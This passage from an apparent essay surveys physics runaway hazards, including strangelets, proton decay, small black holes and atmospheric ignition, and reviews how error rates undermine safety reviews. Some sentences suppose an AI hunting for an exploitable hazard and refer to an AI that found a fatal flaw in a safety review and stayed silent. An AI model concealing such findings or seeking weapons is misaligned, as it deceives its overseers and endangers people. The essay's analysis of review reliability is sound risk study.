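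A small negative strangelet would still have to stay negative as it grew. Madsen, in *Intermediate mass strangelets are positively charged*, showed that strange quarks are scarce in a droplet's surface layer, which adds positive charge. In droplets of intermediate size, this effect is large enough to make the total charge positive even if strange matter in bulk is negative. A strangelet from a collider would have at most about 400 baryons, so it would have to grow through these sizes, where it would begin to repel nuclei and stop growing. Madsen's argument therefore covers more cases than the usual one, though it too depends on a model of how quarks behave in a droplet.

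Kent questioned whether a strangelet's positive charge would prevent a runaway everywhere. He suggested that the pressure inside the Sun might overcome the repulsion, so a spacecraft carrying contaminated laboratory parts could start one there. djbinder calculated that the pressure would not overcome the repulsion even at the Sun's center. A strangelet with more than a modest charge would not absorb a single proton during the Sun's lifetime as an ordinary star.

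### How fast a dangerous strangelet would grow

Dar and colleagues imagined that if a stable, neutral strangelet appeared in the Earth's core, the planet would shrink to a ball about 100 meters in radius, perhaps in an explosion like a supernova. They estimated that the process would take 130 years in a star like the Sun, assuming that protons kept reaching the strangelet at the usual rate for the Sun's core, but they didn't calculate a time for the Earth.

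djbinder reaches a much slower rate by considering the heat. Every proton the strangelet absorbs releases energy, which heats the surrounding gas and makes it expand. Fewer protons then reach the surface, and the strangelet can grow only as fast as the heat escapes. In the Sun this slows growth about a thousandfold. In the Earth's core, where the pressure is far lower, it would take about 6 million years for the strangelet's heat to exceed the heat that already flows out of the planet. After 400 million years its heat would rival sunlight, and the surface would already be far too hot for life.

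These times are rough estimates for a single strangelet. Its radius grows at a constant speed, so its heat output rises with the square of its age. In the same model, a million strangelets that stayed apart would together give off as much heat after 6,000 years as one does after 6 million. An AI that found a way to make neutral strangelets would therefore have found a real danger to the distant future, but even a million of them would act far too slowly to serve as a weapon or a credible threat now.

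Making even one strangelet would be very hard. Strangelets are cold and dense, whereas a collision between heavy nuclei creates a fireball, and Jaffe and colleagues repeat a comparison with making an ice cube in a furnace. They estimated that a strangelet with 20 baryons and a charge of −1, which would need 22 strange quarks, would appear about once in 10⁴⁶ collisions. RHIC's planned ten-year program amounted to about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions. Cosmic rays have also been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years.

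Someone could try to build a strangelet piece by piece from particles that already contain strange quarks, but these typically decay in less than a billionth of a second. The essay's remaining option is to collect strange matter from a converted neutron star. An AI with a modest lead might prove that strange matter is stable, since this is a question about known equations, but it would still have no way to make any.

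### What the lifetime of the proton rules out

Protons contain far more energy than any nuclear reaction releases. A proton's mass is equivalent to 938 MeV, over a hundred times what hydrogen fusion yields per proton. In the Standard Model, the theory that describes all known particles and forces except gravity, the number of quarks minus the number of antiquarks never changes. The proton is the lightest particle made of three quarks, so it cannot decay without breaking this rule. But physicists have no deep reason to think the rule is exact, and it fails in many theories that go beyond the Standard Model. djbinder expects protons to decay, but too slowly to make any practical difference.

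A catalyst could speed this up. Some theories predict magnetic monopoles, very heavy particles with a single magnetic pole, that would destroy protons they met. A gram of monopoles would take a few million years to destroy a gram of protons. Like the chlorine atoms that destroy ozone, each monopole would survive the reaction without producing any more monopoles, so the process could not run away.

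A runaway would need a light particle, here called X, that makes copies of itself as it destroys protons. The simplest reaction of this kind turns a proton into a positron (e⁺), the electron's antiparticle, and an extra X:

X + p → e⁺ + X + X

In quantum theory, a particle on one side of a reaction can be moved to the other side if it becomes its antiparticle. Physicists call this crossing symmetry, and it ties the strengths of the two reactions together. Moving the first X across gives

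p → e⁺ + X + X + X̄

where X̄ is the antiparticle of X. Nothing has to hit the proton to start this second reaction. If X existed and was light enough, protons everywhere would be decaying by themselves, and the better X was at destroying protons, the faster they would decay.

Physicists can test for this by watching a great many protons. The Super-Kamiokande detector, 1,000 meters under a mountain in Japan, holds 50,000 tons of pure water surrounded by light sensors that would register the flash from a decay. In *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton*, Liu, Terada and colleagues (2026) analyzed all the detector's pure-water data, from 1996 to 2020. They looked for a decay much like the one above, into a positron and one unseen massless particle. They found nothing beyond the expected background and concluded that a proton takes at least 1.72 × 10³³ years on average to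 decay this way. If the average were that low, about 80 of the protons they watched would have decayed this way. For a decay into a positron and two pions, *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0π0 and p → μ+π0π0* (2026) sets a limit of 7.2 × 10³³ years.

With limits like these, an X particle made on Earth would take far longer than the age of the universe to destroy its first proton, so *k* would be practically zero. The argument doesn't depend on what X is or which theory predicts it, so it would apply equally to a particle that an AI had just thought of. It has one gap, since a proton can't decay into three X particles if each has more than about a third of the proton's mass. But djbinder notes that such an X would still affect other rare processes inside nuclei, and that experiments limit those very tightly too.

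### Why small black holes don't grow

A black hole loses mass by giving off energy, called Hawking radiation, and gains mass by pulling in matter. If its mass doubles, it radiates a quarter as fast and, in a dense material, pulls in matter four times as fast. The hole therefore evaporates if it is below a critical mass and grows if it is above it.

According to djbinder, a black hole inside a planet can grow only if it starts with at least about the mass of an asteroid a few hundred meters across, squeezed into a space the size of a proton. To swallow the Earth within a year, it would have to start out a billion times heavier than that. The time needed is inversely proportional to the starting mass, so a black hole only just heavy enough to grow would need about a billion years.

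The smallest possible black hole, by contrast, weighs about 20 millionths of a gram and would vanish almost instantly. With existing methods, giving a particle enough energy to make even one this small would take an accelerator nearly as long as the radius of the Milky Way, according to *Destroying the universe*, a companion essay by djbinder.

If space has extra dimensions, gravity might be much stronger at short distances, and a collider might then be able to make black holes. Nobody has observed Hawking radiation from a black hole, so perhaps small ones don't evaporate. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008) examines what would happen if both were true. In some scenarios, the hole would grow so slowly that the Sun would die before it consumed the Earth. In the others, cosmic rays would have made similar holes that destroyed white dwarfs and neutron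 stars long ago, but astronomers still observe such stars. The Earth would therefore be safe even if small black holes didn't evaporate.

### What the inventory leaves out

The essay's argument relies largely on the Standard Model, which has passed every laboratory test for fifty years. The model is still incomplete, since it doesn't explain dark matter or why the universe contains so much more matter than antimatter, and its original form gave neutrinos no mass. New particles almost certainly exist. But to cause a runaway on Earth, a new particle would have to act on ordinary matter, and we would usually see signs of this because that matter would decay on its own. The proton argument is the clearest example.

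This reasoning doesn't apply to strange matter, because a nucleus can't turn into it in small steps. A nucleus could last for billions of years even if a single large change would turn it into something much more stable. If the inventory has missed a product, it is most likely one of this kind, and its absence from nature would tell us little about whether it is stable.

Suppose a physicist had used this method to draw up the same list in 1935. Francis Aston's measurements of atomic masses had already shown that heavy nuclei hold more energy per particle than medium-sized ones, so the list would have included uranium as a possible fuel. But nobody knew of a reaction that would split uranium and release spare neutrons. Szilard had thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933 without knowing which element could sustain one. The physicist would probably have concluded that uranium could not sustain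 a runaway reaction, and the discovery of fission would have proved this wrong within four years.

In 1935, the method would have identified uranium as a fuel but missed the trigger. Several rows in djbinder's table also describe a fuel with plenty of energy and no known trigger. But physicists now know far more about triggers than they did in 1935, because they have measured neutron reactions for hundreds of isotopes. They also have a general argument against unknown triggers for protons, which nobody had for uranium.

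The essay leaves out some kinds of danger. The first version, which appeared in July 2026, claimed in the heading of its conclusion that no superweapon lay between the nuclear bomb and vacuum decay. The later version claims only that new physics does not permit one. It acknowledges that self-replicating systems, such as living organisms or machines that copy themselves, could be very dangerous. It also excludes brute force, such as steering an asteroid into a planet, where the attacker has to supply the energy or move the mass.

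Chemical explosives are feeble, but a chemical change could be disastrous without exploding. In a 1923 textbook, the chemists Gilbert Lewis and Merle Randall calculated that air and water together are not in their most stable state. They hoped that nature would never produce a catalyst for the reaction that would turn the oceans into dilute nitric acid. Somebody would have to manufacture an ordinary catalyst in enormous quantities, but an organism that produced the catalyst would multiply by itself.

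Ozone loss and nuclear winter are not runaways, so the inventory doesn't cover them either. An essay like djbinder's, written in 1950, could have been right about every fuel and included no warning that CFCs would damage the ozone layer.

To show that a planetary runaway is possible, a critic would have to name a fuel that the list omits, or a trigger that multiplies in one of the listed fuels without making that fuel decay on its own. For strange matter, the critic would have to show that it is stable, that its droplets are neutral or negatively charged at every size, and that someone could make the first one. Even then, djbinder's growth estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of many thousands for anyone to be able to use the effect within a human lifetime. These arguments don't rule out slow damage to the atmosphere or oceans.

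## The case that safety reviews cannot settle the matter

An inventory of fuels like djbinder's may contain a mistake that its author and readers have missed. The same is true of safety reviews, so a review's risk estimate is correct only if its reasoning is sound.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this observation into a formula. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the review's argument is sound. Then

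P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A review supplies only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe if the argument is sound. The second half of the formula covers the cases where the argument is flawed. It multiplies the probability of a flaw, P(not A), by the probability of a catastrophe given a flaw, P(X | not A).

Suppose a review puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we give it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and we think that even a flawed argument would leave only a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. The formula gives

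P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Even if the review had declared the disaster impossible, the risk would be almost the same, because setting P(X | A) to zero removes only the first term. But if the review had reported a 10 per cent risk, allowing for a flaw would barely change the figure.

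A mistake can make the reported risk too high or too low, but when the estimate is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower. The essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of an election model that puts the incumbent's chance of winning at 999,999,999 in a billion. If the model is broken, we go back to what we would have believed without it, perhaps that the race is even. So someone who is 99 per cent sure of an argument can let it reduce a risk by a factor of a hundred at most, however small the number it produces.

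The essay also describes a case that needs no correction. Bob holds one ticket in a lottery with a billion players. We might be wrong about how the lottery works, but we would have no reason to think the mistake favors Bob. Doubt about an argument therefore raises our estimate of the risk only if we would have thought the danger greater without the argument.

### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer starts with a theory of gravity, builds a model from the positions, speeds and masses of the relevant bodies, and then calculates their paths. The theory and the model need only be accurate enough for the purpose, so Newton's theory may do even though Einstein's is better. The chance that the whole argument is sound is

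P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

where T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate, and C that the calculations are correct.

Some calculation errors are very simple. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because a contractor's software used imperial units where NASA's required metric ones. Other errors stay hidden until conditions become extreme. A bug in a standard search routine in the Java programming language went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very long lists. Safety reviews also deal with extreme conditions, where reviewers have had few chances to test their methods.

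Ord and colleagues give the Castle Bravo test as an example of a model error, which they attribute to the neglect of lithium-7, though Bates and Chadwick have since called that explanation into doubt. Their example of a failed theory is Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, which he based on how quickly it would cool. Nobody then knew that radioactivity heats the Earth from within, but geophysicists have since worked out that including this heat would barely have changed his answer. His larger mistake was to assume that the interior was rigid, when the rock of the mantle slowly circulates and carries heat upward. His former assistant John Perry made a similar objection in 1895, before anyone discovered radioactivity. Kelvin's mistake was therefore mostly in the model, and a critic could find it using the physics of the time.

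Some omissions are much harder to find. In March 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman, who won a Nobel Prize later that year, wrote to Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Bridgman worried that a planned American underwater atomic bomb test might start a fusion reaction in the sea. He admitted that his field was matter under high pressure and that he knew little nuclear physics. But he thought that even the best human intellect "has not imagination enough to envisage what might happen" far into new territory, and that the case for running even a slight risk of such a disaster looked very weak. He worried less about the world ending than about the public turning against science if it learned that the safety case had been flimsy. Los Alamos's director forwarded the letter to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, and the test went ahead that July.

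Checking every line of a safety review would not address Bridgman's warning, because the review would omit any reaction that nobody has thought of. But his warning applies to every experiment under new conditions, so nobody can use it to decide which ones to stop.

### How often scientific arguments are wrong

To estimate P(not A), Ord and colleagues first looked at how often journals retract papers. The raw rate in MEDLINE, a large biomedical research database, was about 6 in 100,000. Using a statistical model, Cokol and colleagues estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat these rates as a lower bound because many serious errors never lead to a retraction. They also cite a finding that 62 per cent of retractions came from honest error. But Fang, Steen and Casadevall (2012), who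 examined more than 2,000 retracted biomedical papers, attributed two-thirds to misconduct, which is less likely in a safety review that many outsiders will read.

Ord and colleagues used hospital records to estimate how often people make mistakes in simple arithmetic. Across several studies, staff made some error in about 5 per cent of the drugs they administered, and 15 to 40 per cent of those errors were wrong doses. Roughly 1 or 2 doses in 100 were therefore wrong, even though a patient's life might depend on them. Physicists are presumably better at arithmetic and have more time to check it, but Ord and colleagues doubt that physicists are many orders of magnitude better. They consider one mistake per thousand simple calculations a reasonable guess.

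Small error rates add up in a long argument. Dar and colleagues took about 30 steps to derive a limit on the strangelet risk at RHIC of 2 in a billion per year from the observed rate of exploding stars. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the limit.

None of these rates comes from physics, and Ord and colleagues accept that the hard sciences may be less prone to error. A nurse calculates a dose once and under pressure, whereas rival physicists may spend months on a safety review. But repeated checks by physicists and engineers can also fail. The legal scholar Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes how a magnet unit that the American laboratory Fermilab built for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) blew apart during a test in 2007.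 Its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces, and four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had failed to catch the mistake.

*Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (Tooby-Smith, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Tooby-Smith rewrote a widely cited 2006 paper in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The 2006 paper was about a theory with two Higgs fields instead of the usual one. He chose it because it was mathematical and seemed unlikely to be wrong, but its main theorem turned out to be false. The theorem was supposed to give the exact condition under which the energy has a lowest possible value, and he constructed a case that met the condition but had no such value. It was one of the first physics research papers that anyone had tried to check this way.

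One paper can't establish an error rate, but finding a false theorem so early would be surprising if only one paper in 10,000 contained such an error. But the mistake affects only cases on the boundary between stable and unstable, and Tooby-Smith doesn't expect it to change many later results. *To Err Is Human* (2025) found that errors were also common in machine-learning papers. A checker built on the language model GPT-5 reported an average of 4.7 objective mistakes per paper in 2,500 published papers, and human experts confirmed 83 per cent of the 316 reported mistakes they examined.

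P(not A) can mean the chance of any mistake or only the chance of a flaw that destroys the case for safety. Under the first definition, it would be close to 1 for papers like these, but P(X | not A) would be small because hardly any of the mistakes would bear on whether an experiment is safe. Under the second, P(not A) is much smaller and P(X | not A) is larger. Either definition works, but combining P(not A) from the first with P(X | not A) from the second exaggerates the risk. Johnson comes close to doing this when he suggests, based on a study of statistics in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, that the LHC's safety assessment might have a one-in-ten chance of being in error. That study counted faulty results, and most of the faults were slips in rounding or copying.

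### What the formula implies for the Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to the LHC shortly before it opened. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive, so a probability of disaster P(X) is at least as bad as 6.5 billion × P(X) certain deaths. If society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from running the machine, P(X) would have to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The product P(X | not A) × P(not A) is part of P(X), so it would have to be below that limit too.

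"Probing the Improbable", a paper by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, argues that the LHC's safety report should not be the last word on whether the collider is safe. It says it would be bold to put the chance of a flaw in the safety case much below one in 1,000, partly because another collider, RHIC, had run for five years before anyone noticed a gap in an argument for its safety. For the sake of argument, the paper allows a chance of one in 10,000. If the highest acceptable risk of disaster is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, the LHC would then be acceptable only if the chance of disaster given a flawed safety case were below 0.15 per cent (1.5 × 10⁻⁷ divided by 10⁻⁴). The paper considers it overly bold to assume so low a figure without a substantial argument.

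This conclusion depends heavily on numbers they chose as illustrations. In their opening example, they called a disaster "highly unlikely" even if the argument failed, and set its probability at 0.1 per cent. The LHC would have passed with the same value.

A stricter limit would make the test much harder to pass. The physicist Calogero (2001), in *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?*, would accept a risk below one in a trillion per year for a worthwhile experiment. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, started from British rules on radioactive waste, which set a limit of one in a million per year on the risk of killing about five people. Scaling that limit to the world's population gives 10⁻¹⁵ per year. If the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of a flaw, P(X | not A) would have to be below one in 100 billion. Nobody could defend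 such a small probability of catastrophe on the assumption that their own understanding of the physics was wrong, so no single argument of ordinary reliability could meet Kent's standard.

### What follows if an argument fails

The total risk therefore depends on P(X | not A), which nobody can measure. In the example of the one-in-a-billion review, raising P(X | not A) from one in a thousand to one in ten raises the total risk to one in 10,000. Lowering it to one in a billion brings the total back to the figure in the review. Two people can accept the formula and still reach opposite conclusions if one thinks new experiments are intrinsically dangerous and the other thinks they almost never are.

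A flaw in an argument for safety is not evidence of a mechanism for disaster. Kent accidentally provided an example. The published version of his paper doubled one of the risk limits he was criticizing, and he corrected it only after Johnson queried the figure more than a decade later. The error did not affect his argument. Jaffe and colleagues made a related point in their revised RHIC review, in a passage that Calogero quotes. They wrote that an assumption that invalidated the evidence from cosmic rays would not make the production of dangerous strangelets more likely.

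Ord and colleagues address the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They reply that without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel. But this reply also limits their own argument. If a review fails and no plausible mechanism remains, the risks of running and not running the experiment begin to cancel too. Their argument is strongest where physicists took a specific mechanism seriously enough to write a review, and where that review was the main reason to dismiss the mechanism.

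They also apply the formula to their own argument. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that the reviews' figures should stand as reported, a 10 per cent chance that one in a million is right would still put the probability in the original example at about one in 10 million, a hundred times the review's figure.

A second argument can greatly reduce the doubt. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. But if both rely on an assumption that has a one-in-10,000 chance of being false, the chance that both fail is at least one in 10,000. Kent warned that the theoretical and observational arguments about strangelets overlap in this way, because interpreting the observations requires assuming some of the same theory. djbinder's estimate of how slowly a strangelet would grow is more independent,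 since it depends mainly on heat flow and could still hold if physicists were seriously wrong about quarks.

Multiplying the risk estimates from different arguments would also be wrong. Calogero reports that an eminent colleague proposed this, and responds with the example of a box containing one black ball and one white. Theory gives a probability of 1/2 for drawing the black ball, and a record of past draws also gives 1/2, but the probability is still 1/2, not 1/4.

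### Critics, courts and conflicts of interest

Ordinary scientific habits are poorly suited to finding such flaws. As Kent pointed out in his 2000 paper on RHIC, researchers usually ignore a hypothesis with a 1 per cent chance of being right, because they would otherwise get little done. When the Earth is at stake, even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarming. Kent therefore proposed giving the work to two teams, one to make the case for safety and the other to attack it, and wrote his own paper as a contribution to the attack.

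Kent took the idea of using two teams from Calogero. Calogero's blue team tries to assess the risk objectively, his red team tries to show that the experiment is dangerous, and each then criticizes the other's work. Calogero thought that the existing collider reviews were all blue-team efforts and that concern about public relations had affected some of them. Ord and colleagues recommend the same procedure and think that methods of this kind, together with independent replication, could often make errors several orders of magnitude less likely, but they give no data for this. A red team is likely to catch a bad assumption or a wrong sign, but its members know the same physics as the blue team and may overlook the same things.

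Finding a red team without a stake in the result can be difficult. Johnson notes that about half the world's particle physicists use CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, and that all five members of its 2008 safety group came from its own theory division. One of them, John Ellis, later called the reviews "a foregone conclusion", though his reason was that cosmic-ray evidence always settled the matter.

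Johnson asks what a judge should do if somebody sues to stop an experiment. The judge can't redo the physics, and a tiny reported probability means little if the chance of an error in the analysis is far larger. He proposes that courts look at the people and institutions behind the estimate. They could ask whether the reviewers' careers depend on the experiment, how their community treats dissent, and how complicated the safety argument is. Bias could influence the many choices of data and assumptions in a long argument, though it can't make anyone believe that 2 + 2 = 5.

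Courts could also compare what experts say about their own experiment with what they say about other risks. Johnson's example is the physicist Lisa Randall, who was confident that the LHC was safe but warned, when writing about the financial crisis, that experts have conflicts of interest and that even unlikely events need attention if their effects would be large enough. These tests would help a judge decide how far to trust a review, which is a question about P(A). They don't help estimate P(X | not A), and Johnson acknowledges that a faulty assessment would not make the LHC dangerous. A court that used only his tests might stop a harmless experiment because its reviewers all worked for the same laboratory.

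### What a better checker could gain

An AI that found errors more reliably than people do would be most useful where the chance of a flaw in a safety review is much larger than the risk the review reports. Suppose an AI that can detect 90% of flaws finds none in the one-in-a-billion review. The chance of a flaw falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,000, and the total risk falls from one in a million to one in 10 million. If the AI does find a fatal flaw, the risk rises to one in 1,000. More precise calculations within the original argument would change only the one-in-a-billion term, so they could not produce either result.

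By the same numbers, an AI that wants a hazard to exploit is unlikely to find one that a safety review missed. Only about one such review in a million would be flawed and miss a real disaster. Even if 1 per cent of reviews were flawed and 10 per cent of the flawed ones missed a disaster, the figure would be one in a thousand. Physicists have written at most a few dozen reviews of possible global catastrophes, so at that rate the chance that any of them missed one would be a few per cent. An AI could also study experiments that nobody has reviewed, or design its own, but error rates in reviews are no guide to how many hazards it would find there.

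Whether a review catches an error also depends on the kind of error. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its starting assumptions, but it can't check whether those assumptions describe nature. It would catch Tooby-Smith's false theorem but not Bridgman's unimagined reaction. Language models can read more widely and question the assumptions. *FLAWS* (2025) used language models to insert 713 errors into peer-reviewed papers, each error serious enough to invalidate a main claim. GPT-5 located 39 per cent of them when allowed ten guesses per paper. Current models would probably do better, but the test covered only errors that had been planted in the text. To find an effect that the whole field has overlooked, a model would have to know or work out physics that is not in the paper.

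A laboratory could use such a system as its red team, at far less cost than a second group of physicists. This would remove many of the flaws that another AI might exploit. But if the laboratory relied on one system alone, and that system found a fatal flaw, it could stay silent, as the AI that read the review did.

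## How the risk of igniting the atmosphere was calculated and rechecked

Physicists' first safety review of a possible global catastrophe was the calculation that an atomic bomb could not ignite the air. They have had eighty years to check it, but in 2026 someone rechecked it with help from an AI and found a mistake.

### Teller's question

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met in Berkeley, California, to work out how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, was already thinking about a bigger weapon, in which the heat of an atomic bomb would ignite a large vessel of deuterium. In a 1991 interview published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015), Hans Bethe recalled that Teller came into the office one day and asked what the same heat would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release a lot of energy, so one explosion might ignite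 the whole atmosphere.

The question alarmed J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group and would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), he took a train to discuss it with Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Chicago laboratory, at Compton's vacation home in Michigan. Compton later recalled deciding that they needed more experiments to be sure. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to fuse, and found it "just incredibly unlikely". He said his result quickly convinced Teller, and convinced Oppenheimer when he got back.

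Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Bethe relied on theory. The electric repulsion between nuclei forms a barrier that slow ones rarely get through. In 1928 George Gamow had worked out how to calculate the chance of a particle getting through such a barrier. Ten years later he and Teller used the method to calculate how fast nuclei fuse inside stars, so the physicists in Berkeley were applying an established theory to nitrogen.

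The same worry came up in Germany. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not assure him that a chain reaction would stay under control. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Speer's remark that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the idea of turning the Earth into a glowing star. Germany had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942, largely for practical reasons.

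Atmospheric ignition was therefore never a fully hidden hazard. The people who could have triggered it thought of it three years before they had a bomb, while looking for a better weapon. Teller needed to know whether a fission bomb could ignite deuterium, and the same calculation with different numbers applies to air.

By the time of the first test, code-named Trinity, on July 16, 1945, most of the physicists treated the idea as a joke. Enrico Fermi offered bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe told Horgan that he was completely certain it wouldn't, and that he worried only about whether the bomb would go off. But James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the project's senior administrators, saw a flash far longer and brighter than he had expected, and for a moment thought the atmosphere had ignited.

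Three months later, Teller told Fermi in a letter that a hydrogen bomb had no chance of igniting the air. He added that the risk had been greater at Trinity, because the physicists were then relying on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller was arguing for the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make the earlier test look riskier. But his remark fits the evidence, since before Trinity nobody had seen what a nuclear explosion does to air.

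Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full calculation in LA-602, a secret Los Alamos report dated August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity and five months after Percy Bridgman's letter about the underwater test. Konopinski and Teller seem to have written an earlier report in 1943, which remains unpublished, so the argument that reassured people before Trinity may have differed from the one in LA-602.

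### Where "three in a million" comes from

Many accounts say that the Manhattan Project put the chance of destroying the world at slightly less than three in a million. The figure comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly* by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. As Inside Science quotes the article, Compton told Buck he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Buck added that the calculated figure was slightly less.

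According to Buck, three in a million was therefore the most risk that Compton would accept, not the result of a calculation. It would be a strange coincidence if a calculated result had fallen just below his limit. LA-602 compares the energy that hot air would gain with the energy it would lose, and gives no probability of disaster. Turning that comparison into a probability would have required estimating how likely each input was to be wrong, and there is no record that anyone did this.

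Compton was also a poor witness on this point. He was describing a conversation from seventeen years earlier, and Bethe told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations by Bethe or Konopinski. Bethe wrote in 1976 that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In her article, Compton also says that accepting slavery under the Nazis would be better than running the chance of ending humanity, which is hard to reconcile with going ahead when that chance was almost three in a million. Horgan later gave the chance as one in three million, about a ninth of Buck's figure.

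The three-in-a-million figure is useless as an estimate of the danger, but it may indicate how much risk the project's leaders would have tolerated. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that risk amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, seven times the limit that Ord and colleagues used as an example for the Large Hadron Collider.

### How much energy the air could gain

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller chose to err on the side of "exaggerating the dangers" wherever they were unsure, so that if the air did not ignite even under assumptions that were too pessimistic, it would not ignite in reality.

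They first looked for the most dangerous reaction. Nitrogen makes up most of the air, and its nuclei are much less stable than those of oxygen, carbon or argon, so they have more energy to release. Two nitrogen nuclei can rearrange themselves in several ways. The one that worried the physicists most produces magnesium and a fast helium nucleus, also called an alpha particle:

¹⁴N + ¹⁴N → ²⁴Mg + ⁴He + 17.7 MeV

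Another outcome, a single silicon nucleus and a gamma ray, releases more energy. But reactions of this type are rare, and the gamma ray would carry much of the energy away from the hot region. LA-602 therefore assumes that every reaction releases 17.7 MeV, although most possible reactions release less.

The physicists also had no measurements of the cross-section, so they assumed that two nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch. This gives a cross-section of about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimeters, roughly the area of a large nucleus). In one version, they applied this value at every energy, as if the nuclei didn't repel each other. In a second version, they reduced it at energies below about 8.5 MeV, the height of the repulsive barrier between the nuclei.

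The energy gained by each nucleus per second is then

½ × *n* × σ × *v* × *Q*

where *n* is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimeter (4 × 10¹⁹), σ is the cross-section, *v* is the average speed at which two nuclei approach each other and *Q* is the energy released. The factor of ½ is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei. Physicists often give very high temperatures as energies, with 1 MeV equal to about 11.6 billion kelvin. At that temperature *v* is about 5,900 kilometers per second, and each nucleus gains an average of 0.42 MeV per microsecond. Four times the temperature would double the speed, and so double the gain.

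They also considered other reactions. An explosion over the ocean could add hydrogen to the air as steam, but hydrogen's cross-section for reacting with nitrogen is only about 1 barn. The protons, neutrons and alpha particles from one fusion might also strike fresh nitrogen before they slowed down. The highest cross-section measured for neutrons and alpha particles was only about an eighth of a barn. Neither effect could add much to a calculation that already assumed 2 barns.

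### How much energy the air would lose

Fusion gives its energy first to fast-moving nuclei, which pass it to other nuclei in collisions. They pass it to electrons much more slowly, because a nitrogen nucleus is about 25,000 times heavier than an electron. The electrons still heat up, and they emit X-rays called bremsstrahlung (German for "braking radiation") as they swerve past the charged nuclei. Air lets most of this radiation through, so in a small enough region the energy escapes and can't reheat the nuclei or keep the reaction going.

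The safety factor is the energy lost this way divided by the energy gained from fusion. At a factor of 2, hot air loses two units of energy for every unit it gains, so it cools and the reaction stops.

*(Don't fear) the strangelet* gives a simplified version of the calculation in an appendix. If the electrons are as hot as the nuclei and every collision counts at the full cross-section, the gain and the loss both rise with the square root of the temperature and the square of the density. In this simplified version, temperature and density therefore cancel out, and the safety factor is a constant, between 3 and 4 with the numbers in LA-602, however hot the bomb or dense the air.

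Three corrections turn the constant into a curve:

- At low temperatures, few nuclei get through the barrier, so there is far less fusion than the simple version assumes. Losses exceed gains by thousands of times.
- As the temperature rises, the electrons lag further behind the nuclei. Cooler electrons radiate less, so the safety factor falls.
- At very high temperatures, the electrons move at close to the speed of light and radiate much more strongly, so the safety factor rises again.

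The curve in LA-602 reaches its lowest point, about 1.6, at a temperature just above 10 MeV. This was the only result the physicists called disquieting. A 60 per cent margin is thin for a calculation that depends on a cross-section nobody had measured.

LA-602's pessimistic assumptions make the safety margin look smaller than it was. The safety factor is inversely proportional to the cross-section, so if the true value were 1 barn instead of the assumed 2, the minimum safety factor would rise from 1.6 to 3.2. LA-602 also makes ignition look easier than it is by assuming that all the energy from each fusion stays where the fusion happened, and by leaving out the cooling of hot air as it expands.

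### Why no bomb could heat enough air

The physicists' second argument has a much larger margin. A temperature of 10 MeV is more than 100 billion kelvin, thousands of times hotter than the center of the Sun. Heating a tiny pocket of air this much would not ignite the atmosphere, because the alpha particles from fusion would escape and deposit their energy in the cold air outside. LA-602 estimates that the hot region would need a radius of at least 57 meters.

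A sphere of that size contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. Heating them to 10 MeV would take at least 6 × 10³² MeV, or more than 20,000 megatons, without counting the energy needed to heat the electrons. Splitting every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium or plutonium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV, so a bomb would have to split more than a million kilograms. The Trinity bomb split about one kilogram. A bomb would actually need far more fuel than this, because at most 1 per cent of a fission bomb's energy would be available to heat the nuclei in the air. Most of the rest leaves as radiation.

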